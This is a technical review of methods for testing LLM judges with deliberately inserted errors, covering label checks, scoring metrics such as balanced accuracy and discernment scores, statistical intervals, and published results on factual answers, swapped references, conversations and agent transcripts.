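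Neutral edits need checking too, since a paraphrase can accidentally change a fact. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only spelling and punctuation and assumed that the original labels still held, without checking each item. That assumption is reasonable for a missing comma but riskier for a full paraphrase. For *Brittlebench* (2026), which alters benchmark questions, GPT-5 checked 2,400 edited questions and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Experts also checked 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and edit type.

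*REFLECT* has a good set of questions for human review. Two annotators checked that each altered version contained the intended error, that the reference didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major damage. *Time to REFLECT* reports a kappa of 0.86 between the annotators, who settled their disagreements by discussion. It is also worth asking reviewers whether the change deserves a lower score, as in FBI's review. The builder should also hide which version is altered, withhold the generator's explanation until the reviewer has given a first verdict, and mix in some neutral edits so that "no damage" is sometimes the right answer.

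When nearly every item is valid, two reviewers can agree on most items without agreeing on which ones are invalid. Suppose each reviewer rejects three items out of 100, with no overlap. They agree on 94% of the items, yet kappa is about −0.03, because two people who each accepted 97% at random would agree about as often. The builder should report kappa along with how many items each reviewer rejected and how many both rejected.

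If people can't review everything, they can review all the items that a verifier flagged as doubtful and a random sample of those it accepted. The sample lets them estimate how many false labels remain. Some tools, such as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), include a validation step before the judge runs.

### How false labels limit the score

Suppose a test has 1,000 altered answers, but 80 of the edits did no harm. A perfect judge marks down only the other 920, so its measured detection rate is 92%. A judge that marks down every altered answer scores 100%.

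More generally, if f is the share of harmless edits, d is the judge's detection rate on real errors and a is the share of harmless edits that it marks down, then:

recorded detection rate = (1 − f)d + fa

For a perfect judge, d is 1 and a is 0, which leaves 1 − f. This limit depends on the scoring rule. If the judge must choose one of two answers, with no ties allowed, a perfect judge will pick the reference in about half of the 80 harmless pairs and score 96%. If those 80 edits improved the answers, it will score 92%. Neutral edits can also be mislabeled. If 5% of them actually damage the answer, a perfect judge will have a recorded false-alarm rate of 5%.

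False labels can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose 100 altered answers are all labeled wrong, but 10 of the edits are harmless. Judge A catches 80 of the 90 real errors and marks down none of the harmless edits, so it scores 80%. Judge B catches 75 real errors but also marks down eight harmless edits, and it scores 83% because those eight mistakes count as catches. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier research which found that wrong labels in common benchmarks can lead people to choose the worse model.

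The limit on a judge's recorded rate can differ greatly between defects in the same test. For *Beyond Binary Detection*, a model attempted about 454 wrong answers of each of nine types, and a separate check kept only those that were really wrong. All 454 passed for one type, but only 301 (66%) did for another, which imitated the errors in the original dataset. The judge caught 53% of those 301. Without the check, its recorded rate would have been 35%, assuming it accepted the other 153 answers, and even a perfect judge could only have reached 66%.

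An audit allows a rough correction to the detection rate. The best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 71.6% of the inserted errors. If 5% of the items were invalid, as the two clear failures in the audit suggest, and the system flagged none of them, it found about 75% of the real errors. The figure rises to 87% if the five ambiguous items, which only one person had read, were also invalid.

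## Running the judge and scoring its verdicts

Once the items have passed their checks, the tester runs the judge on them and turns its verdicts into rates. These rates depend on how the tester counts ties, small score changes and objections to the wrong thing, so it is best to write down the counting rules before looking at any verdicts.

### Setting up the run

The prompt, scale, model version and provider have to stay fixed throughout the run. Chen and colleagues point out that several companies may offer the same model at different numerical precision, and a service that forwards requests can switch between them without notice. They chose one provider for each judge and repeated any request that went to a different one.

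A judge may grade the same answer differently when run again, even with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to 0. When Chen and colleagues had each judge regrade the same items at this setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same grade every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 41% of the time. A tester who scores each answer once could mistake this variation for a reaction to an edit.

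*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that measures this variation first. It runs the judge several times on each unmodified item, takes the most common verdict or the mean score as the baseline, and records how often the runs disagree. It then makes harmless and harmful changes to the judge's prompt and rubric, the question or the answer. The table shows results for 1-to-10 scores on chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) and right-or-wrong verdicts on school mathematics (GSM8K). Kimi K3 generated the changes.

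| Dataset and judge | Changed on repeat | Changed by harmless edits | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

A judge that gives consistent verdicts on repeated runs can still react to irrelevant changes. On a third dataset, where judges compare pairs of answers based on web searches, Gemma changed 0.4% of its verdicts when rerun on the same inputs but 13.8% after harmless edits. Detection rates also depended on which model made the changes. When Qwen3.8-Max made them instead of Kimi K3, detection rates differed by 7.5 percentage points on average, and by 19 points for DeepSeek on GSM8K.

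The same cut-off should apply to harmless and harmful edits. In the MT-Bench example, Hassell and colleagues ignored a one-point change after a harmless edit but counted any drop after a harmful one as a detection. Suppose a judge's score falls by one point by chance on a fifth of repeats. Under these rules, that variation would cause no false alarms, but about a fifth of the harmful edits would count as detected even if the edits had no effect on the judge's scores.

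In pairwise comparison, the tester shows the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose that, over 100 pairs, the judge picks the reference both times in 60, changes its choice with the order in 30, and calls 10 a tie both times. If a detection requires picking the reference in both orders, the detection rate is 60%. If the tester averages the two orders instead, the rate is 80% with ties counted as half and 83% with ties left out.

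The strict rule is the easiest to interpret, as long as the tester also reports how many failures were ties, split verdicts or clear preferences for the altered answer. Under this rule, a neutral edit counts as a false alarm only if the judge picks the original both times.

The tester also needs a rule for replies that the software can't read. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) count these replies against the judge, as a miss if the answer is faulty and as a false alarm if it is correct.

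### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy

Once the tester has decided what counts as marking an answer down, balanced accuracy combines the detection rate (d) and the false-alarm rate (a):

balanced accuracy = (d + 1 − a) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered answers that the judge marks down and the share of neutral edits that it leaves alone. A judge that marks down everything or nothing scores 0.5. The table compares two imaginary judges, each tested on 100 altered answers and 100 neutral edits. The last three rows assume that 5% of real answers are faulty and that each judge's two rates are the same on real answers as in the test.

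| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers marked down | 90 | 70 |
| Neutral edits marked down | 60 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Faulty answers caught, per 1,000 real answers | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 real answers | 570 | 47.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7% | 42% |

Judge A has the higher detection rate, but only about 1 in 14 of its alarms is correct. Even with judge B, more than half of the alarms are false, because sound answers outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1.

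Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure because plain accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are right) and F1 all depend on the mix of items. FBI had 1,884 altered answers and 516 neutral edits. With that mix, judge A's plain accuracy would be 79% and judge B's 75%, even though A has the lower balanced accuracy. A's F1 would also be higher, at 0.87 to B's 0.82, but with equal numbers of each kind B's would be higher, at 0.80 to A's 0.72.

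They also show that balanced accuracy suits a judge used to compare models. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, which is d − a, and the difference between the shares of answers a judge flags for two models is J times the true difference in their error rates. Suppose 5% of one model's answers are faulty and 10% of another's. Judge B (J = 0.65) would flag 8.25% and 11.5% of them, a difference of 3.25 points. Judge A (J = 0.30) would flag 61.5% and 63%, and random variation could much more easily hide that 1.5-point difference.

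A tester who knows d and a can reverse this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind, using rates estimated from answers that people have labelled. In the notation here:

true share of faulty answers = (share flagged − a) / (d − a)

For judge B, this gives (0.0825 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.05, which matches the 5% assumed at the start. Dividing by J also multiplies any error in the share flagged by about 1.5 for judge B and 3.3 for judge A.

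Balanced accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally important, which may not suit a particular product. Per 1,000 real answers, judge A catches 10 more faults than judge B but raises about 522 more false alarms. Judge A is therefore the better choice only if catching one more fault matters more than avoiding about 52 false alarms. That could be true if the fault is a dangerous drug dose, but it is unlikely if the fault is a clumsy sentence.

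A different cut-off can also reverse a comparison. Suppose judge A scores out of 100 and its scores often move by a point or two for no good reason. If the tester counted only drops of five points or more, A might have 80 detections and 5 false alarms, a better result than B's. Llama-3-70B's low miss rates in FBI came from a looser cut-off, which counted any score below full marks as a detection.

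Chen and colleagues handle this by asking each judge for a graded score and applying the cut-off themselves. They then compare judges at cut-offs where at least 90% of neutral edits leave the verdict unchanged. At these cut-offs, their seven judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of neutral edits on average, but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that made a scientific claim go beyond its evidence. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1% of those edits. Ideally the cut-off comes from a separate set of items, because choosing it on the test items tends to overstate the judge's performance.

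### When an unchanged score is not a miss

These measures count an unchanged score as a miss, but one misspelling in a long answer may not deserve a lower mark on a five-point scale. Suppose a judge measures quality exactly, then rounds to a whole number from 1 to 5. If the misspelling lowers the exact score by 0.1 points, the rounded score changes only when the original answer's exact score was less than 0.1 points above a rounding boundary. That would be true of roughly one answer in ten, so the judge's detection rate would be about 10%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same misspelling would take off 2.5 points and lower nearly every rounded score.

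Right-or-wrong verdicts are even coarser. In the GSM8K test, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the correct labels on at least 96% of the original answers but detected only 41% to 68% of the damaging changes. Some of the undetected changes may have made a solution worse without making it wrong. In the MT-Bench example, DeepSeek detected none of the errors that broke a formatting requirement. It may have missed them or treated them as too minor to deduct a point.

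The fairest solution is to ask human reviewers how many points they would deduct for each defect on the judge's own scale. The tester can then count an unchanged score as a miss only when the reviewers would deduct at least one point. For smaller defects, the tester can use a finer scale or check whether the judge mentions the error. A finer scale is likely to pick up more random variation, though, so it needs more repeats.

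It also helps to report unchanged scores separately from scores that rose, because a judge that scores a damaged answer higher than the original has made a clearer mistake than one that scores them the same. Answers already at the bottom of the scale should be left out, as in MAWILE, because their scores cannot fall.

### Naming and locating the error

A lower score doesn't show that the judge found the inserted error. The tester can ask for more specific evidence, as in this table for the Apollo 11 answer with the wrong year.

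| Measure | What counts as a detection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | The score falls | The judge may have objected to something else |
| Aspect score | The score for factual accuracy falls and the one for coherence does not | Judges often confuse aspects |
| Naming the error | The judge writes that the landing was in 1969, not 1968 | Someone has to match the judge's wording to the inserted error |
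| Locating the error | The judge quotes "20 July 1968" | Missing content has no location, and a judge that quotes the whole answer will always include the error |

Shah and colleagues show how much the judge's stated reason can matter. They used 48 internet standards that newer documents had replaced. The judge received a question (for example, which document specified a protocol on a given date), an answer citing one document, and descriptions of both the old and new documents. It returned a list of findings, each with a reason chosen from a fixed set, such as "replaced", "content error" or "unsupported". An outdated citation counted as caught only if the judge reported that the cited document had been replaced.

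With both descriptions available, counting only objections that gave the right reason barely changed the detection rate. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 38 of the 48 outdated citations and gave the right reason for 37. The reason mattered much more on answers that correctly cited the newer document. Claude objected to 19 of 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22, but neither said that any of these documents had been replaced or was not yet published. A tester who counted every objection would have concluded that both judges were bad at telling current documents from old ones. The researchers suspect that the judges raised these other objections because the question used the older document's title.

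Checking the judge's reason made more difference to the detection rate when the judge had less information. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11.

Even when a test checks the judge's reasons, it also needs correct answers for comparison. For each outdated citation, Shah and colleagues made a control by changing the date in the question to one before the replacement existed, which made the same answer correct. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the strongest judges, but it also wrongly objected to the document's status in 43 of the 48 controls. Its balanced accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false alarms to five.

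A fixed list of reasons can also keep a judge from reporting a problem. In another part of the study, the prompt included an official-looking record that wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. Gemini passed 23 of those citations without objection. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list, Gemini gave that reason for 14 of the 24. The original list already had an "other" category, so an "other" option with a free-text explanation may not be enough, and it is worth trying the list on a few items first.

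Naming errors and scoring answers are partly separate abilities. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, had three open models list the errors in a text, rate the severity of each and then give an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then edited the list and had the model produce the score again. Adding a critical error that supposedly ruined the whole text changed the score in only 19% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Some texts already had the lowest score, but even texts with high initial scores often stayed well above the minimum.

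A program can calculate the score from the listed errors, with a fixed penalty for each level of severity. Terentowicz and colleagues note that TIGERScore, an earlier metric, does this but correlates less well with human ratings. For testing, it is simpler to report both the score and whether the judge named the error. The score matters most if the judge will rank models, but if someone will use its comments to correct answers, naming the error is more important.

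### DHP and the discernment score

Some researchers use a significance test instead of a detection rate. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DHP Benchmark*, took 100 reference texts from each of six datasets and damaged them in several ways, from deleted letters to shuffled sentences. Judges scored the originals and the altered texts separately on aspects such as coherence and fluency. (DHP stands for Discernment of Hierarchical Perturbation.)

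For each kind of damage and each aspect, they apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in the texts' scores by size and compares the total ranks of the falls and the rises. If the damage had no effect on the scores, the two totals should be similar. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of seeing falls outweigh rises by at least as much as they did.

That gives one p-value per aspect, which they combine with a formula based on the harmonic mean:

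p = 1 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₘ)

Finally, they convert the combined p-value into a discernment score, D = ln(p) / ln(0.05). A D of 1 corresponds to p = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a D of 2 to p = 0.0025.

The printed formula has 1 in the numerator, where a harmonic mean would have m, the number of aspects. If there are four aspects and each has a p-value of 0.2, the printed formula gives 0.05, while the correct harmonic mean is 0.2. The judge therefore just reaches significance under the printed formula, although it showed no significant reaction on any aspect. With four aspects, the missing m adds 0.46 to every score.

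A second version of the score uses expert weights, which add up to 1 and so avoid this problem. Ten experts each chose the aspect that a given kind of damage should affect most. If four chose coherence, one consistency and five fluency, the weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5:

p = 1 / (0.4/p₁ + 0.1/p₂ + 0.5/p₃)

The weights are meant to reward judges that lower the score for the right aspect, but a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest p-value. Suppose the judge clearly lowers only the consistency score, with p-values of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.5. The combined p-value is about 0.01 and D is about 1.5, so the judge passes comfortably, even though nine of the ten experts chose an aspect whose score did not clearly drop.

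Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested had average scores above 1. GPT-4-Turbo did best on nearly all tasks. On summaries of scientific articles, it was the only model to stay above 1 for every kind of damage. These models are now out of date.

### Why a significant difference may be small

Suppose a judge scores 10 of 100 damaged texts one point lower than the originals and scores the other 90 the same. If the damage had no effect, each of the 10 changes would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall, so the probability that all 10 are falls is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The discernment score is 2.3, well above the threshold, but the judge has missed 90% of the errors.

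The score also grows with the size of the test. With 1,000 texts and the same 10% detection rate, it would be about 23. A significance test can show that a judge reacts, but the detection rate and the average drop show how much. DHP has no neutral edits either, so a judge that marked down every changed text would score very well.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, test for a trend across several levels of damage. They fit a straight line:

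P = β₀ + β₁n + ε

P is the judge's performance, n is the level of damage and ε is random variation. The slope, β₁, is the change in performance for each extra unit of damage. The judge is run five times at each level to test whether the slope is significantly below zero.

Their experiment corrupted the judge's input data and measured accuracy against known labels, so it didn't test how the judge scores altered answers. The judge, GPT-5-mini, classified texts and made predictions from tables of numbers. As the corruption increased, its accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of 138 tabular classification datasets and 5 of 21 tabular regression datasets. They suggest that where accuracy didn't fall, the model may rely on shortcuts. It may also have been close to guessing from the start, since its accuracy on uncorrupted data was lower on those datasets.

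To use this method with inserted errors, the tester can replace accuracy with the judge's score and the noise level with the severity level. The slope then uses all the severity levels, but it can hide where the score drops. Suppose the average score is 8 for the reference, 8 after mild damage, 8 after moderate damage and 4 after severe damage. The fitted slope is −1.2 points per level, which suggests a steady decline, although the average fell only after severe damage. The tester should therefore also report the average score at each level.

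The slope test can also give a statistically significant result even when the effect is tiny. Running the judge more often on the same items makes the estimate more precise, but adds no evidence about other answers.

### BabelJudge's reliability score

*BabelJudge* combines several measures into a single number. It takes ten reference answers in each of English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, and applies its five rules (cutting, shuffling or repeating sentences, changing numbers and removing names) at two severity levels. This makes 100 pairs per language, which the judge sees in both orders. The formula is:

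R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))

Accuracy is the share of choices that favour the reference. Consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. Position bias is the difference between how often the reference wins when it comes first and how often it wins when it comes second. The last factor penalises a preference for padding, and v is how often the judge prefers an answer with repeated sentences.

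The table gives the published results for a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. The last two rows follow from the accuracy and consistency, assuming no ties.

| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.660 |
| Consistency | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.480 |
| Position bias | +0.070 | +0.090 | −0.040 | −0.080 |
| Reliability | 0.700 | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.550 |
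| Reference chosen in both orders, of 100 pairs | 63 | 67 | 59 | 40 |
| Altered answer chosen in both orders, of 100 pairs | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The reliability scores follow from the formula:

English: (0.6 × 0.815 + 0.4 × 0.630) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.070) = 0.741 × 0.944 = 0.700

Swahili: (0.6 × 0.660 + 0.4 × 0.480) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.080) = 0.588 × 0.936 = 0.550

The padding penalty did not affect any of these results, because it applies only when v is above 0.5 and the highest v was 0.25.

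The paper states that Swahili is 23 points below Hindi, but the difference is 16 points (0.714 − 0.550 = 0.164), a relative fall of 23%. The abstract also says accuracy understates the gap, but the accuracy gap is larger, at 17.5 points. The text gives an average reliability of 0.614, while the four scores in the table average 0.665.

The judge still looks worse in Swahili, and the gap is clearer under the strict pairwise rule than in the combined score. The judge chose the reference in both orders for 67 Hindi pairs but only 40 Swahili pairs. In English and Hindi, it never chose the altered answer in both orders, so all of its failures were verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

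The formula's treatment of ties is a more serious problem. Ties don't count towards accuracy, but two ties on the same pair count as consistent. A judge that called 80 of 100 pairs a tie in both orders and picked the reference in the other 20 would have a perfect reliability score of 1.00, although it detected only 20% of the errors. This probably didn't affect the published results, since every accuracy is an exact multiple of 1/200, which suggests the judge declared no ties.

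Some of the edits may not have changed the text. One rule removes "capitalised/entity-like tokens", but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. Unless the program has another way to recognise names, this rule does nothing in those languages. The number rule does nothing to an answer without digits, and a program that looks only for the digits 0 to 9 would miss numbers written in either script's own digits. Hindi often ends sentences with a vertical stroke instead of a full stop, so a program that doesn't recognise the stroke could treat a whole answer as one sentence and have nothing to shuffle.

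The paper doesn't report how many answers each rule changed. If a rule left an answer unchanged, both orders would give the judge the same prompt. A judge without random variation would then pick the same position twice, and the software would misleadingly record an inconsistent verdict. Each rule accounts for 20 pairs per language. Hindi had 33 inconsistent pairs and Arabic had 36, so the capital-letter rule could have left all 20 answers unchanged in both languages. But English had 37, so the totals don't suggest that unchanged answers were more common in Hindi or Arabic. Comparing the original and altered text would show which answers were unchanged.

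### Uncertainty when items share a reference

The 100 pairs in each language come from only ten reference answers. If the judge is less accurate on the subject of one answer, it may miss several of the ten errors inserted into that answer, so the 100 results are not independent.

The usual formula for the effective number of independent items is n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the number of items, k is the number made from each reference and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reference. If ρ were 0.3, the 100 pairs would be equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Under the strict rule, English scored 23 points higher than Swahili. The margin of error is about 13 points if all the pairs are treated as independent, but about 26 points if ρ is 0.3, in which case the difference could be due to chance. The paper also doesn't describe the ten answers as translations of each other,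 so the Swahili questions may have been harder.

The standard solution is to resample whole references, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw references at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Take every altered answer and neutral edit made from each one, counting them twice if the reference came up twice.
3. Calculate the detection rate, false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy.
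4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) does this with 5,000 draws, keeping all four answers to each prompt together. To compare two judges, the tester uses the same draws for both and calculates the difference for each draw.

References that allow more edits can also dominate a pooled rate. Suppose the judge catches all eight errors made from one reference and neither of the two made from another. The pooled detection rate is 80%, but the average of the two references' rates is 50%. Chen and colleagues average the rates across references and resample whole source sentences. Their interval for the 12-point difference between changes in scope and changes in strength is 5 to 19 points.

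The test set has to record which reference each item came from. An earlier analysis for *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge's prompt affects its verdicts, inferred this from the items' names and, for two of the benchmark's four tasks, wrongly treated items from the same source as unrelated. Correcting the intervals did not change the conclusions, but the analysis program now stops if it can't identify an item's source.

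If each reference supplies only one item, the tester doesn't need to group the items, but the ordinary bootstrap is still a poor choice for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared interval methods on yes-or-no results. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time with 15 items and 88% with 50. Wilson intervals, which come from a simple formula, contained it 96% of the time with 15 items and 95% with 50.

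Judge B raised five false alarms on 100 neutral edits, so the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate is about 2% to 11%. If 5% of real answers are faulty, anywhere from 25% to 63% of its alarms could be correct, even if its detection rate is known exactly. The number of neutral edits therefore matters as much as the number of altered answers.

Resampling can't make up for having too few references. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few sources, as with the ten references in *BabelJudge*. With the same 200 judgements per language, *BabelJudge* could have used 100 references with one edit each, spreading the five rules and two severity levels across them.

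## How judges perform on factual answers, conversations and agent transcripts

Judges do well on some kinds of output and badly on others, partly because the tests define success differently.

### Factual answers

In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?", 2025), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues at Eurecom, a French research institute, tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer becomes less accurate. They took 100 questions with long answers from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. A language model paraphrased each answer, and a parser picked out details that could be changed, such as dates and quantities. They excluded any detail that shared a word with the question, used a model to rank the rest by importance, and split the top-ranked ones into four groups. They then changed one more group at each step, which gave four increasingly wrong versions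 of each answer. Including the versions without inserted errors, there were 500 answers.

The researchers compared six LLM judges with the factual correctness metric from the RAGAS software. This metric splits the answer and the reference into individual claims, checks which claims in each text are supported by the other, and combines the results into an F1 score. They also built a cheaper version, in which an open-weight model splits the text and a small classifier decides whether one claim follows from another. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the level of damage, where −1 is ideal. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Kendall's depends only on the order of the values.

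| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Claim by claim (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim by claim, with classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
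| Claim by claim, with classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Llama 3.3 70B gives the fairest comparison because it was used both to split answers into claims and to score whole answers. It tracked the inserted errors better when it only split the text into claims.

The design favours the claim-by-claim metric, though, because the damage level and the metric are both roughly counts of wrong details. A judge that gave every undamaged answer full marks and every damaged one the lowest mark would never miss an error, but its Pearson correlation with the damage level would be only −0.71, about the same as that of the better LLM judges.

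Some of the damage also doesn't affect the answer to the question. One item asks who the United States won its independence from. The first three altered versions get dates and other details wrong but still say the colonies were no longer under British rule. Only the fourth changes this to Spanish rule. A judge that mainly graded whether the answer was right could reasonably give the first three similar scores. So the study is good evidence that checking claims one by one measures the amount of damage better, but weaker evidence that it finds more errors.

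*ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of science answers, tests more directly whether a judge can notice an error. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o picked the correct one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It located the error in 66% of answers where the edit negated a statement, but in only 47% where the edit replaced one term with another. A negated sentence often clashes with the text around it, which may make the error easier to find. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap between the two kinds of error is probably more useful than the scores.

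### Changing the reference instead of the answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones to test whether judges would follow them. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and 452 from a fourth. Each question had an original reference, a wrong one, and an answer matching each. They instructed the judges to grade the answer against the reference in the prompt.

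For a question about the number of University of California (UC) schools, the original reference is 10 and the swapped one is 126. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged each combination correctly on the 1,000 NQ-Open questions when the swapped reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Reference in the prompt | Answer to grade | Correct verdict | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
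| 10 | 10 | Correct | 94.5% |
| 10 | 126 | Incorrect | 98.5% |
| 126 | 10 | Incorrect | 91.7% |
| 126 | 126 | Correct | 26.8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected an answer that matched the reference when both were false, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues chose swapped references that matched errors in a judge's own knowledge, the judge lost almost no accuracy. Judges also lost less accuracy on facts that change quickly, where their knowledge is less reliable.

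Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps, but reduced the loss on all four datasets with plausible wrong references.

GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, which doesn't fit well with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness persists in more capable models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost at most 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. A smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, still lost 40 points on SciQ with random swaps, but it made the opposite mistake from GPT-4o. It accepted 93% of the answers that matched the false reference, but correctly rejected only 24% of the true answers that contradicted it.

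Following a reference that contains an error is a different ability from finding an error inserted into an answer. If an answer dates the Moon landing to 1968, a judge that knows the right year can use that knowledge to catch the mistake. If the reference has the wrong year, the same knowledge leads the judge to a verdict this test counts as wrong. A high score on swapped references therefore shows that the judge follows the reference, and even a judge that knows nothing about the subject could get a perfect score.

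When a reference answer conflicts with what a judge learned in training, whether the judge should follow it depends on the reason for the conflict. Ignoring the reference produces wrong grades if it is newer than the judge's training data, but may help if it contains a mistake.

### Conversations

*RankJudge*, by Tang and colleagues, tests judges on conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. Each of its 652 pairs has one good conversation and one with a flaw in a single turn. The judge has to pick the better conversation, identify the flawed turn and choose the flaw from a list of seven. It gets credit only if all three answers are right.

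The researchers rated the judges and the pairs on one Elo scale. If a judge has rating R and a pair has difficulty D, the judge's chance of getting the pair right is 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)). Of the 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest. The two hardest flaws were failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant (median difficulty 1525) and burying the answer in a disorganised reply (1475). Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest (both 849). The table applies the formula to pairs of median difficulty.

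| Judge | Rating | Failure to ask for clarification | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1st) | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 (2nd) | 1867 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (11th) | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b (21st) | 762 | 1% | 38% |

These percentages don't distinguish between missing a flaw and mislabelling it. The weakest judges overused the label "evasion" by up to 42 percentage points. Scoring only whether judges noticed a flaw narrowed the gap between them but barely changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.97).

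The hardest flaws also have the least certain labels. The researchers read 120 pairs and found 17 with ambiguous or wrong labels, 11 of which were supposed failures to ask for clarification. They removed the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, and 23 of those 34 were also supposed failures to ask for clarification. Automatic checks rejected 130 of 174 attempts to make a reply disorganised, usually because the reply was still clear, and only 30 pairs reached the final set. A judge may be right to find nothing wrong with some of these conversations.

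Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Tang and colleagues reviewed its mistakes and wrote four new prompts to address them. These added hints about the flaws, a direct comparison of the candidate flaws, decision rules, or step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6. The researchers advise changing the judge rather than the prompt, although they tested the new prompts on only one model. They suspect that Opus 4.7, which controls how long it reasons, stopped too early.

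Two judges' rankings depended heavily on which model generated the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the main set, on which it ranked 2nd and Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. On a smaller set written by Opus 4.7, with 107 usable pairs, Opus 4.7 rose to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell to 7th. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but one model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a judge could not gain by preferring its own text. It seems more likely that a judge detects a flaw more easily when the same model decided what that flaw should look like. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* found no such advantage for related judges.

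### Graded texts and edited transcripts

RAND, a US research organisation, built *Judge Reliability Harness* to test any judge that grades texts or records of AI agents at work. An agent transcript can run to many messages, and changing one may make later ones inconsistent. The software therefore edits a transcript in stages:

1. A planning model reads the transcript and the rubric, and lists changes to particular messages.
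2. An editing model makes the changes one at a time, while another model keeps a summary of the conversation so far.
3. A verifying model can check that the result now breaks the rubric.
4. A person accepts, corrects or rejects it.

The team tried this on 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. People had to change messages in 14 of the 16, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with its edits. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations (87.5%), while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 (68.75%).

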